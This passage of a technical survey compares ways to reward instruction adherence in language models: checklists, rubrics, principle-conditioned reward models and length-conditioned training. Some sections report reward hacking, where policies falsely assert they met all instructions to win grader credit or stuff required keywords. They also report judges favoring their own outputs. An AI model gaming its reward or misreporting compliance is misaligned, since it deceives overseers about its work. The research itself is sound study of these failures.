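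Experiments mostly favor the all-or-nothing reward. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with each reward and measured how often its responses satisfied every criterion in AdvancedIF. The rate was 51.4% before training, 58.1% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% with the fraction reward. The benchmark's own scoring is all-or-nothing, which favors that reward. The fraction reward did better on multi-turn conversations (64.4% against 56.4%) but left single-turn performance at 49.8%, well below the starting 60.7%.

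*Rubrics to Tokens* compares the all-or-nothing rule with the fraction rule on three smaller policies. The all-or-nothing rule gave higher accuracy for all three on IFBench, the benchmark that tests policies on unfamiliar constraints, and for two of the three on IFEval. With a Llama policy of 3 billion parameters, training on the fraction became unstable and IFEval accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, while the all-or-nothing rule raised it to 76.2%.

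### Checklists built from failures

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). The paper tests two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct way, a language model extracts yes-or-no requirements from the prompt, but these may do little more than repeat the prompt. In the other, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt, then a model with 72 billion parameters lists the ways a response could fail and rates the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

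The researchers compared the checklists by hand on 50 prompts. Those built from failures scored 90 for testing one thing per item and 82 for comprehensiveness, while the direct ones scored 68 and 74. GPT-4o compared them on 500 prompts and found the failure-based checklists slightly less comprehensive, but preferred them overall. Policies trained on the failure-based checklists followed constraints better than those trained on the direct ones on two of three benchmarks, and about equally well on the third.

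The 72-billion-parameter model scores a response on each item from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 of these scores to reduce noise. If a short program can check the item exactly, they average the program's result, 0 or 100, with the model's score. The model's score therefore counts for half even on these items, so a response that violates a constraint can still score 50 if the model misses the violation.

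They applied the method to 130,000 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item. In each pair, they preferred the response with the higher weighted average of item scores. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without sampling new responses during training.

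For comparison, four other graders chose the preferred responses. Two were scalar reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The other two used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, one scoring UltraFeedback's four attributes and the other giving a single overall score. The first three benchmarks in the table measure how well a policy satisfies constraints. The last two measure its win rate against a GPT-4 model on general requests, and AlpacaEval's win rate is adjusted for length.

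| Preferences from | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four attributes | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

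Only the checklists improved every score. Skywork produced the largest gains on general requests but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, the opposite of what a developer would want for adherence.

The comparison with the single overall score is the most informative because both methods use the same judge. Writing out the criteria helped the judge even without the verifier programs, which could account for some of the difference. The policy trained without these programs satisfied every constraint in 73.8% of FollowBench tests, compared with 70.3% for the policy trained on overall scores and 75.3% for the full method.

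In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. When it graded the checklist items instead, the translation scored 95 and the fragments scored 0. The program passed both responses, so in this case the judge's checklist scores corrected the program's error.

The gains also extended beyond countable features. On FollowBench's content constraints, which limit what an answer may discuss, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists and fell to 52.8% with Skywork.

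The paper's title overstates its results. Skywork beat the checklists by more than four points on AlpacaEval. On IFEval's strictest measure, the share of prompts with every constraint met exactly, checklist training raised the policy's score only from 72.5% to 72.6%. The advantage on InFoBench is also uncertain. The published policy scored 81.5% instead of 84.1% when Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *OpenRubrics*, though the starting model also scored lower, at 76.0%.

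On the fixed pairs of responses in RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the checklists chose the better one 80.7% of the time, more often than ArmoRM but less often than Skywork (89.9%). Skywork was therefore better at recognizing polished responses to the wrong prompt, but the policy trained with it followed constraints less well than the one trained with checklists.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

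*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to prompts whose requirements are mostly unstated. A medical question, for example, rarely lists the facts that a good answer needs. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a language model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

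The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using two kinds of reward aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each rubric item separately, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

They also trained a policy on a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correct information, similar to the named attributes of the previous view. This policy did worse than the policies trained on rubrics written for each prompt, which supports the claim that fixed criteria miss what particular prompts require.

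Another experiment used 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Policies trained on a judge's overall rating scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric generated without a reference answer gave 32.0%. A rubric generated with the reference answer reached 35.9%, about the same as a human-written rubric (34.8%). A good part of the full method's gain therefore comes from information in the reference answer, and most chatbot prompts don't come with one.

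Implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads the rubric and gives one rating, produced the best policies overall. This complicates the view that grading items separately keeps quality out of adherence scores, since a judge giving one rating can let good style make up for a missed item. But Gunjal and colleagues were not trying to separate the two. Under their guidelines, rubrics should cover style and logical coherence as well as accuracy.

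### Hard rules and principles

OpenRubrics separates instruction adherence from general quality more clearly. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which describe general qualities of a good response. To write a rubric, a language model reads the prompt with better and worse responses, extracts the requirements, and turns the differences between the responses into principles. Its instructions forbid principles that mention any specific fact or topic. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it agreed with the original preferences at least half the time, and used it only for the pairs where the judge agreed.

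Rubric-RM consists of two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on this data. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses the rubric to compare two responses. The judge that produced the judgments in the training data was instructed to start with a "gatekeeper criterion", the most important rule that can be checked without opinion.

In one test case, similar to the example about the sky, the prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models chose a response with several paragraphs, and one gave its detail as the reason. Rubric-RM chose the single-paragraph response because the other one broke the limit.

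The table gives accuracy on two RewardBench 2 subsets, on pairs in which one response violates a FollowBench constraint, and on RewardBench's Chat category.

| Judge | Precise constraints | Focus | FollowBench pairs | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 13.2 | 63.4 | 81.7 | 89.6 |
| The same, with a rubric from GPT-4.1-mini | 42.5 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, with its own rubric | 8.1 | 44.0 | 71.3 | 74.2 |
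| Rubric-RM, 8B | 34.4 | 82.2 | 76.1 | 88.2 |

Adding a rubric tripled the Gemini judge's accuracy on precise constraints but lowered its score by ten points on Chat, where general quality usually determines which response is better. The untrained Qwen model's results show that a rubric helps little if a weak model writes and applies it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare Rubric-RM's judgments with those of other judge models, not with scalar reward models. The two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models described earlier both did better than Rubric-RM on precise constraints, and the larger one also did better on Focus. This comparison is rough, since Rubric-RM compares two responses at a time and the protocols may differ. Still, the results give no sign that an 8-billion-parameter rubric system detects violations better than a much smaller scalar model trained on enough good comparisons.

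Rubric-RM can be compared directly with scalar reward models through the policies trained on their preferences. With DPO from the same starting model, the Rubric-RM policy scored 79.5% on IFEval, while the Skywork and ArmoRM policies both scored 76.0%. On InFoBench, the scores were 83.0% for Rubric-RM, 82.0% for Skywork and 83.5% for ArmoRM. The Rubric-RM policy also nearly matched the Skywork policy on length-adjusted AlpacaEval (41.3% against 41.5%), so it gave up little general quality. The scalar models' results come from Viswanathan and colleagues, who trained with a learning rate about ten times as high, so the IFEval difference may not be entirely due to the rubrics.

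### Training the grader, and the policy that praised itself

AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts cover single requests with many constraints, long conversations, and developer instructions that apply throughout a conversation. Human experts wrote the prompts and rubrics, but He and colleagues needed models to write both for training at scale. After training on expert rubrics, a generator reproduced experts' criteria with an F1 score of 0.79, up from 0.64.

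The grader started out much worse. Without training, Llama 4 Maverick had an F1 score of 0.515 for agreement with experts on whether responses satisfied each criterion. Learning to imitate experts' written evaluations raised this to 0.656, and reinforcement learning that rewarded each verdict matching the expert's raised it to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini, which grades the benchmark, scored 0.723. Both the reward and the reported gains therefore depend on graders that still disagree with experts fairly often.

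Early in training, the policy learned to exploit the grader by adding claims to its responses that it had followed all the instructions. The grader sometimes gave credit for these claims. For example, when a teacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then repeatedly revised and reprinted the set. Another policy, which used the untrained grader during training, counted the exclamation points in a party invitation and kept rewriting it.

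Training the grader helped, and He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires it to be complete, with no sentence cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, although the evidence they give is a comparison of sample responses. Later studies, including work on a method called Rubric Dropout, examine hacking in rubric-based training more closely.

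The trained policy gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, another benchmark with rubrics, but only 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored about 90%.

### Generic quality inside the rubric

The two added criteria are the same for every prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues also added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight, because their early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To meet it, a response must address the request without unnecessary material and in a tone that suits the context. Both groups started with criteria drawn from the prompt and found that a policy could satisfy them with text users would not want.

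Generic items also end up in checklists unintentionally. In RLCF's five-item checklist for a question about how dyspraxia affects command at fire incidents, logical flow and concision account for 39% of the total weight, though the user mentioned neither. In the OpenRubrics example with the paragraph limit, five of the eight items are principles such as a consistent tone.

A rubric that mixes hard rules with general principles can still separate instruction adherence from quality if its items are labeled, as in OpenRubrics. A developer can then look at the scores on the hard rules alone, or require a response to pass them before the principles count. But if all the items are simply averaged, the penalty for breaking a rule depends on how many other items the rubric has. A response that breaks the length limit loses half the reward under a two-item rubric, but only a tenth if eight style items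 are added.

Rubrics can also be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a missing or vague criterion lets a faulty response pass. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics written without examples may capture a prompt's broad intent but miss the detailed criteria that human experts include. A bad rubric can be worse than none, as in a result cited by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), where simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judge models, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The survey also cites a result on 1,147 difficult pairs, where human-written rubrics improved accuracy by an average of 27% over generated ones.

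### Generic quality inside the verdict

Even a rubric made up only of the prompt's requirements will not isolate adherence if polish affects how the judge grades each item. Suppose the grade on item $k$ is

$$s_k = v_k + h\,g(y) + e_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the correct verdict, $g(y)$ is the response's prompt-free appeal, $h$ is the amount of it that leaks into each grade, and $e_k$ is random error. The average over $K$ items is

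$$\bar s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k v_k + h\,g(y) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k.$$

Adding checklist items or sampling the judge more often reduces the random error but leaves $h\,g(y)$ unchanged. In the invented figures for the two answers about the sky, the polished answer led by 3 in prompt-free reward. If it fails one of two checklist items, it outscores the plain answer when $h$ exceeds about 0.17. If it fails one of ten, an $h$ of 0.034 is enough. A small leak therefore does more harm when a long rubric is scored by simple averaging.

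A common precaution is to grade each criterion in a separate call to the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) and Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source grading framework, *Autorubric* (2026), both do this to avoid the halo effects found in human ratings. The grader from He and colleagues instead reads the entire rubric at once. Separate calls prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response each time, including its headings and confident phrases.

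*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judge models that scored student essays on several traits. The models evidently show the effect, since an average correlation of 0.26 between trait scores (range 0.15 to 0.49) remained in a statistic designed to remove real differences between essays. On two essay sets that allowed a direct comparison with two human raters, no model showed a larger halo effect than the more halo-prone human. The traits were graded qualities of writing, and the effect may be smaller for a yes-or-no question about a word limit.

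Yet a judge's verdict on a factual item can depend on more than the item. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used constraints from IFEval, for which programs supply the correct verdicts. When a response had failed an item, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written the response themselves, even though authorship has no bearing on whether a response contains a required keyword. This bias is different from a bias toward polish.

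LLM judges appear to be particularly weak at assessing length. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic conversations, with a separate call for each criterion. It identified 70% of the responses labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too verbose. A judge like this would often approve the polished answer's length, which a program that counts sentences would reject. Some developers go further and train only on constraints that a program can check.

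Training with a lenient judge does not always lead to long responses, however. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on part of AdvancedIF, with the same Gemini model grading each criterion. At the best checkpoint, the average score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795 and responses were a third shorter. When a different judge graded new responses, the gain shrank to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance with 81 prompts.

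None of these experiments keeps a violation fixed and varies only the polish around it, which would measure $h$ directly.

### Credit for the words that matter

*Rubrics to Tokens* addresses a different problem, in which a reward for following instructions also reinforces unrelated qualities of the response, even when every verdict is correct. This happens because GRPO applies a response's reward to all its tokens. If a polished response earns its reward by avoiding a forbidden word, training also reinforces its headings and confident tone.

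The method trains a second network to predict how relevant each token is to each constraint. Its training data includes compliant responses that a language model has edited slightly to break a constraint, as well as responses written without sight of it. A strong language model marks the relevant passages. For token $t$ and constraint $k$, with predicted relevance $p_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1, the token's reward is $+p_{k,t}$ if the response satisfies the constraint and $-p_{k,t}$ if it does not. The method standardizes these rewards within each response and averages them over the constraints to get $A_{\text{token}}$. The training signal for each token is then

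$$A = A_{\text{response}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{token}},$$

where $A_{\text{response}}$ is the usual GRPO value for the whole response.

Across three policies and several benchmarks, this method raised the share of responses that satisfied every constraint by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the best ordinary training, and took about 8.5% more computing time. The relevance scores affected accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, IFEval accuracy was 85.2% with the trained network's scores, 83.0% with equal weights on all tokens and 70.4% with random weights.

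Most of the signal still goes to the whole response, so headings still receive some of the reward. Standardizing within a response also removes the token-level signal when every token is equally relevant, as when an instruction demands all capital letters. A two-sentence limit is probably similar, because no particular words in a five-paragraph answer violate it. If the judge wrongly passes an item because the response is polished, the method directs the mistaken reward to the words that broke the instruction.

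## The view that the reward model should be told what to judge

A checklist changes with the prompt, but developers may also want different rankings for the same prompt. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough. If someone asks each of them why the sky is blue, no single ranking of a short and a long answer suits both. On this view, a reward model should take its criterion as an input and rank answers by it.

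The criterion can come from the developer or from the user. A developer can write a principle, such as "prefer concise responses", and give it to the reward model along with the prompt and the response. A user can put the criterion in the prompt, as in "In two sentences, explain why the sky is blue." An ordinary reward model already receives the prompt, so applying the user's criterion requires no new input, only training data that teaches the model to use it.

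### A principle from the developer

RewardAnything replaces the usual reward $r(x,y)$ with a score $S(P,x,y)$, where $P$ is a principle in plain language. To isolate adherence, a developer might write "Judge only whether the response meets every requirement in the prompt."

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, 150 for training and 50 for testing, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. Several language models answered each training prompt while trying to follow a principle. Four strong judge models, including GPT-4.1, then scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it. An algorithm merged the four rankings by looking for the longest sequence of answers whose order at least three judges supported. This gave about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

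The model is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. It takes in the principle, the prompt and all the responses at once, writes its reasoning, then gives each response a score from 1 to 5 and a place in a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, mostly to match the merged rankings. The penalty for swapping two responses was larger when their quality differed more.

Their benchmark, RABench, combines the 50 unused principles with prompts from RewardBench. The same four judges ranked the responses, and the researchers kept the 1,002 rankings that two human checkers both accepted. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly.

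| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 63.0 |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |

RewardAnything does about as well as GPT-4.1, which helped to define the right answers. But the version without principles still got two-thirds of the pairs right, and FsfairX, which wasn't trained to use principles, did better. The right answer for many of the pairs evidently doesn't depend on the principle. All the responses in a list come from models trying to follow the same principle, and the stronger models probably both follow it better and write better. RABench also doesn't test the same responses under different principles, so it doesn't show directly whether the ranking reverses when the principle changes.

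RM-Bench gives clearer evidence, because its Hard comparisons set a plain correct response against an elaborate wrong one. Yu and colleagues supplied a principle that puts factual accuracy above length and style. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies an averaging error in the published scores. After correction, RewardAnything scored 85.6% on Easy comparisons and 81.5% on Hard ones, so elaborate style hardly affected it. The Skywork model in the table received the same principle as a system prompt and scored 89.3% on Easy and 52.6% on Hard. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 76.4% and 74.4%. These scores contain the same error, which inflates them by a few points. RewardAnything's resistance to style therefore seems to come from the base model and the principle, while training made it more accurate at every level.

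But the scoring instructions partly undo the separation by reserving the top score for "Perfect adherence + excellent quality". A response that follows the principle perfectly in plain prose may not receive that score.

### Principles taken from people's comments

Wang, Zeng and their co-workers at NVIDIA derived their principles from short comments that human annotators had written on responses in the HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model turned each comment into principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators of a response had raised something similar, which cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

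They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to say whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is

$$r(P,x,y) = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No}).$$

This reward is zero when the model assigns equal probability to both verdicts, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has no meaningful zero. Computing it requires generating only one token, compared with up to 2,048 for RewardAnything. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

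To test whether reward models follow principles, they built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of responses in which three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. One of its seven principles is "adherence to prompt requirements". The table compares accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | PrincipleBench | Prompt requirements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
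| Bradley–Terry, similar data | 89.2 | 64.2 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Given a principle, one token | 85.5 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| Given a principle, written reasoning | 88.9 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| RewardAnything | 85.6 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 75.3 |

Naming the criterion helped a great deal when the criterion was accuracy and the wrong response looked better, but it made no difference when the criterion was adherence. This is probably because a response that misses a requirement is usually worse overall, so an ordinary reward model already ranks the pair correctly. A stated principle ought to matter when the compliant response is otherwise the worse one, but PrincipleBench does not select for such pairs.

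The models that reason in writing did worse than both scalar models on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness even when the principle concerns something else. The scoring rule was also stricter for RewardAnything, because judges that compare responses had to choose correctly in both orderings of the pair.

Using the reasoning version as the training reward raised a Qwen3-32B policy's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when the Bradley–Terry model was used. The written reasoning may have contributed as much to the gain as the principles did, and Arena Hard does not specifically test constraints.

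### A criterion given by example

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the reward model a set of example comparisons instead of a stated principle. Their model, ICRM, produces a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$ for each response. The utilities serve as rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, and the confidence scores determine the model's certainty in the resulting probability.

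With 64 examples from the relevant domain, ICRM scored 70.8% on RM-Bench, up from 60.5% with one example. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored 70.2% without any examples, so the examples mainly recovered what ordinary training provides. But when Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, ICRM followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of test pairs, an adaptation that ordinary reward models cannot make.

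However, examples are a poor way to tell a reward model to judge adherence. If the preferred response in every example both follows its prompt and reads better, the examples don't show which of the two it should judge.

### A criterion in the user's prompt

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models take a length limit in the prompt into account. They paired responses with the same content but different lengths and set a word limit that only one response in each pair met. Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons chose the compliant response 49% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing.

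An existing method, LIFT, addresses this by adding length limits to ordinary training pairs. Suppose people preferred the five-paragraph answer about the sky to the two-sentence one. LIFT puts "Answer the following instruction using 50 words or less" before the prompt and swaps the labels, so the short answer is now preferred. Mao and colleagues swapped labels in the same way when they added length requests to SHP. Cai and colleagues extended LIFT to minimum lengths as LIFT-plus and found that reward models learned the limits quickly. In most cases, though, the models became no better at judging content, or slightly worse. Swapping the labels marks the weaker answer as preferred, so the easiest thing for a model to learn is that the limit outweighs everything else.

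Their own method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), never puts the two responses into the same added comparison. It holds one response fixed and compares two prompts. For the chosen response $y_c$, it creates a prompt $x^-$ by adding a limit that $y_c$ breaks. For the rejected response $y_r$, it creates $x^+$ by adding a limit that $y_r$ meets. The chosen response should score lower under $x^-$ than under the original prompt, and the rejected one should score higher under $x^+$. The loss is

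$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x^-,y_c)\big) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(r(x^+,y_r) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Training combines these comparisons with the original ones, so the model still learns which response people preferred.

If the reward is a sum of a prompt-related part $a$ and a prompt-free part $g$, the difference inside the first term becomes

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x^-,y_c) = a(x,y_c) - a(x^-,y_c).$$

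The response is the same on both sides, so the prompt-free reward cancels, as does any fixed correction for length. A network therefore cannot lower this loss by learning what good responses look like. The table illustrates this with invented rewards for the two answers about the sky, with and without a 50-word limit, for $\lambda = 1$.

| Reward model | Plain, no limit | Polished, no limit | Plain, limit | Polished, limit | Loss |
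|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| The same, after subtracting for length | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Uses the limit | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.18 |

Subtracting for length ranks the plain answer first under both prompts, even though people preferred the polished answer when there was no limit. Only the last model changes its ranking when the prompt includes the limit. Subtraction can preserve a reward model's existing sensitivity to the prompt, as calibration did in the earlier example, but it cannot add sensitivity that the model lacks.

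The design allows a different shortcut because the two prompts differ, so the prompt-only offset $c(x)$ no longer cancels. If the response broke every added limit, the network could lower its scores whenever a prompt contains a limit. Cai and colleagues saw this when they left out the second term. The model penalized even responses that met the limit, and accuracy on length limits fell to between 33% and 45%. Using both terms removes most of the incentive, since a limit then lowers the correct score in some comparisons and raises it in others.

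### What length training achieved

The test measured content separately from length. GPT-4o rewrote each pair of responses into two versions, one where the better response was shorter and one where it was longer, so a preference for length doesn't help. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on three instruction-tuned models. Rc-RM is the reward model trained with the new loss.

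| Base model | Content: ordinary | Content: ODIN | Content: Rc-RM | Limits: ordinary | Limits: LIFT-plus | Limits: Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 51.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 84.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 49.0 | 95.2 | 93.3 |

The offset shortcut can't explain the results on limits, because both responses in each test pair share a prompt. Rc-RM roughly matched LIFT-plus on limits and judged content much better than the ordinary model or ODIN. Cai and colleagues also took pairs in which the better response was shorter and gradually raised the word limit. The reward gap should widen when only the shorter response complies and shrink back once both do. It did both for Rc-RM, but after LIFT-plus training it did not return to its starting value.

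The size of the content gains is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 11 to 17 points, even though the added comparisons hold no new information about content. On another preference dataset, HH-RLHF, it rose by only 3 to 6 points. All the reward models trained for five epochs, although Wang and colleagues stopped training their Bradley–Terry model after one because such models tend to overfit. The ordinary models may therefore have been weaker than necessary.

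Cai and colleagues also adapted DPO into a method called Rc-DPO. Because the prompts in a comparison differ, its loss uses the joint probability $\pi(x,y)$ of prompt and response instead of the $\pi(y \mid x)$ used in ordinary DPO. In principle, a policy could lower this loss by making some prompts less probable without changing its answers.

In practice, the answers did change. The researchers gave policies word limits averaging 180 words and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with its starting model's. A Llama policy trained with LIFT-plus always stayed within the limit, but its answers averaged 35 words and won 1% of comparisons. When trained with Rc-DPO instead, the Llama policy also always complied, but its answers averaged 90 words and won 65%. The judge's instructions favored conciseness, which may have helped Rc-DPO against ordinary DPO but makes the low win rate of LIFT-plus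 more striking, because its answers were so short.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A model that has learned to respect word limits may still ignore a required keyword or a ban on bullet points. Cai and colleagues say their framework applies in theory to other instructions, and they tested it on format. But they first retrained the reward models on format data, and they measured whether the models chose correct answers despite distracting formats. Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points. The method evidently works for a second bias, but the experiment doesn't show that training on length helps with format, or that the model obeys format instructions. A direct test would train a model on length limits alone and then test it on other kinds of constraints.

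RewardAnything generalizes to principles absent from its training. However, the same researchers wrote all 200 principles, and a new principle about tone may closely resemble one from training.

Proponents can reply that transfer matters less when the data is easy to produce. If a program can check a constraint, a developer can attach it to an existing response and know whether the response meets it, without new responses or human labels. In the length experiments, 40% of the added comparisons gave more than 60% of the gain in content accuracy. This reply doesn't apply to a request for a funny tone, because someone would have to judge which responses comply.

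### When a principle conflicts with the model's usual preferences

Yu and colleagues give an example in which the principle calls for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave a serious refusal a score of 1 and a playful response that listed tools for the theft a score of 2. However, its accompanying ranking placed the refusal higher. Only the scores put the principle ahead of harmlessness, so the result depends on whether a developer uses the scores or the ranking. The system prompt contributes to the conflict because it puts the principle above general preferences but also forbids endorsing harmful content.

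Judges also add their own rules when the criteria they receive don't settle a comparison. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judge models on comparisons where each response was better on some criteria and the stated rule supported no winner. Without written reasoning, the judges handled every case that had a clear answer, but still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. They tended to favor the response that was better on more criteria, though the stated rule didn't call for this. A principle such as "follow the instructions and write well" also supports no winner when the better-written response breaks an instruction.

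Yu and colleagues reply that the principle should specify which goal comes first. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" worked less well than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred". Adding rules for conflicts between goals improved results greatly, and a principle instructing the model to consider only correctness reached 82.5%. For adherence, the principle would specify that a response that breaks a constraint always ranks below one that meets it. None of these experiments tests such a principle on pairs where the compliant response is otherwise worse.

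### Who chooses the principle

The benchmark results assume that someone has already chosen a suitable principle. Wang and colleagues picked a different one for each part of a benchmark. On RM-Bench's safety prompts, they used "safety compliance" where the model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" where it should answer, which reveals much of the correct judgment. When they used accuracy as the only principle, the reward model's overall score fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still beat the Bradley–Terry model, which scored 78.5% and 68.9%, but lost most of its advantage on JudgeBench.

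DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, two judge models from 2025, write their own criteria, so users don't have to. Wang and colleagues object that users then cannot specify or replace the criteria. But a model that accepts any criterion can accept a bad one. When ICRM followed reversed labels, it favored the more harmful or dishonest responses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied how much small changes in a principle's wording, or deliberate manipulation of it, would alter RewardAnything's judgments.

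They respond to the broader worry by arguing that ordinary reward models also have criteria, which annotators applied but many public datasets never document. A written principle at least lets people see the criterion and dispute it.

To judge adherence, a developer could use one principle for every prompt, "meets every requirement in the prompt", and leave the details to the user. But developers may also want principles of their own, and these can conflict with a user's request. RewardAnything's instructions include no rule that puts the user's constraints first. If a principle favors brevity and the user asks for five paragraphs, a model that followed the instructions closely could score a two-sentence answer above a five-paragraph one.

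## The view that adherence should not be rewarded apart from quality

Every remedy so far tries to score adherence separately from whatever else makes a response appealing. The opposing view is that a separate score makes a poor training target, because users rarely want a constraint met for its own sake. Someone who asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue wants a good explanation that is also short. If the reward covers only the length limit, a policy can earn full reward with two sentences that don't explain anything. So the reward should always include the quality of the answer.

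### Training on constraints that a program can check

Most of the evidence comes from IF-RLVR, a training method from Pyatkin and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They take ordinary requests from a public dataset and append up to six constraints, such as a required keyword or a number of paragraphs. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and short programs check every constraint. GRPO then reinforces the responses that satisfy more constraints, regardless of whether they answer the request.

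The table shows how this affected an 8-billion-parameter policy from the open Tülu 3 family. It also includes the mixed reward that Pyatkin and colleagues proposed as a correction.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

AlpacaEval's requests have no constraints appended, so the policy got worse at ordinary conversation too. In one training failure that shows how this happened, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required five keywords, six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The policy answered by repeating the keywords in bold over and over.

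The mixed reward adds a scalar reward model's opinion of the response. Let $V$ be the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0, \end{cases}$$

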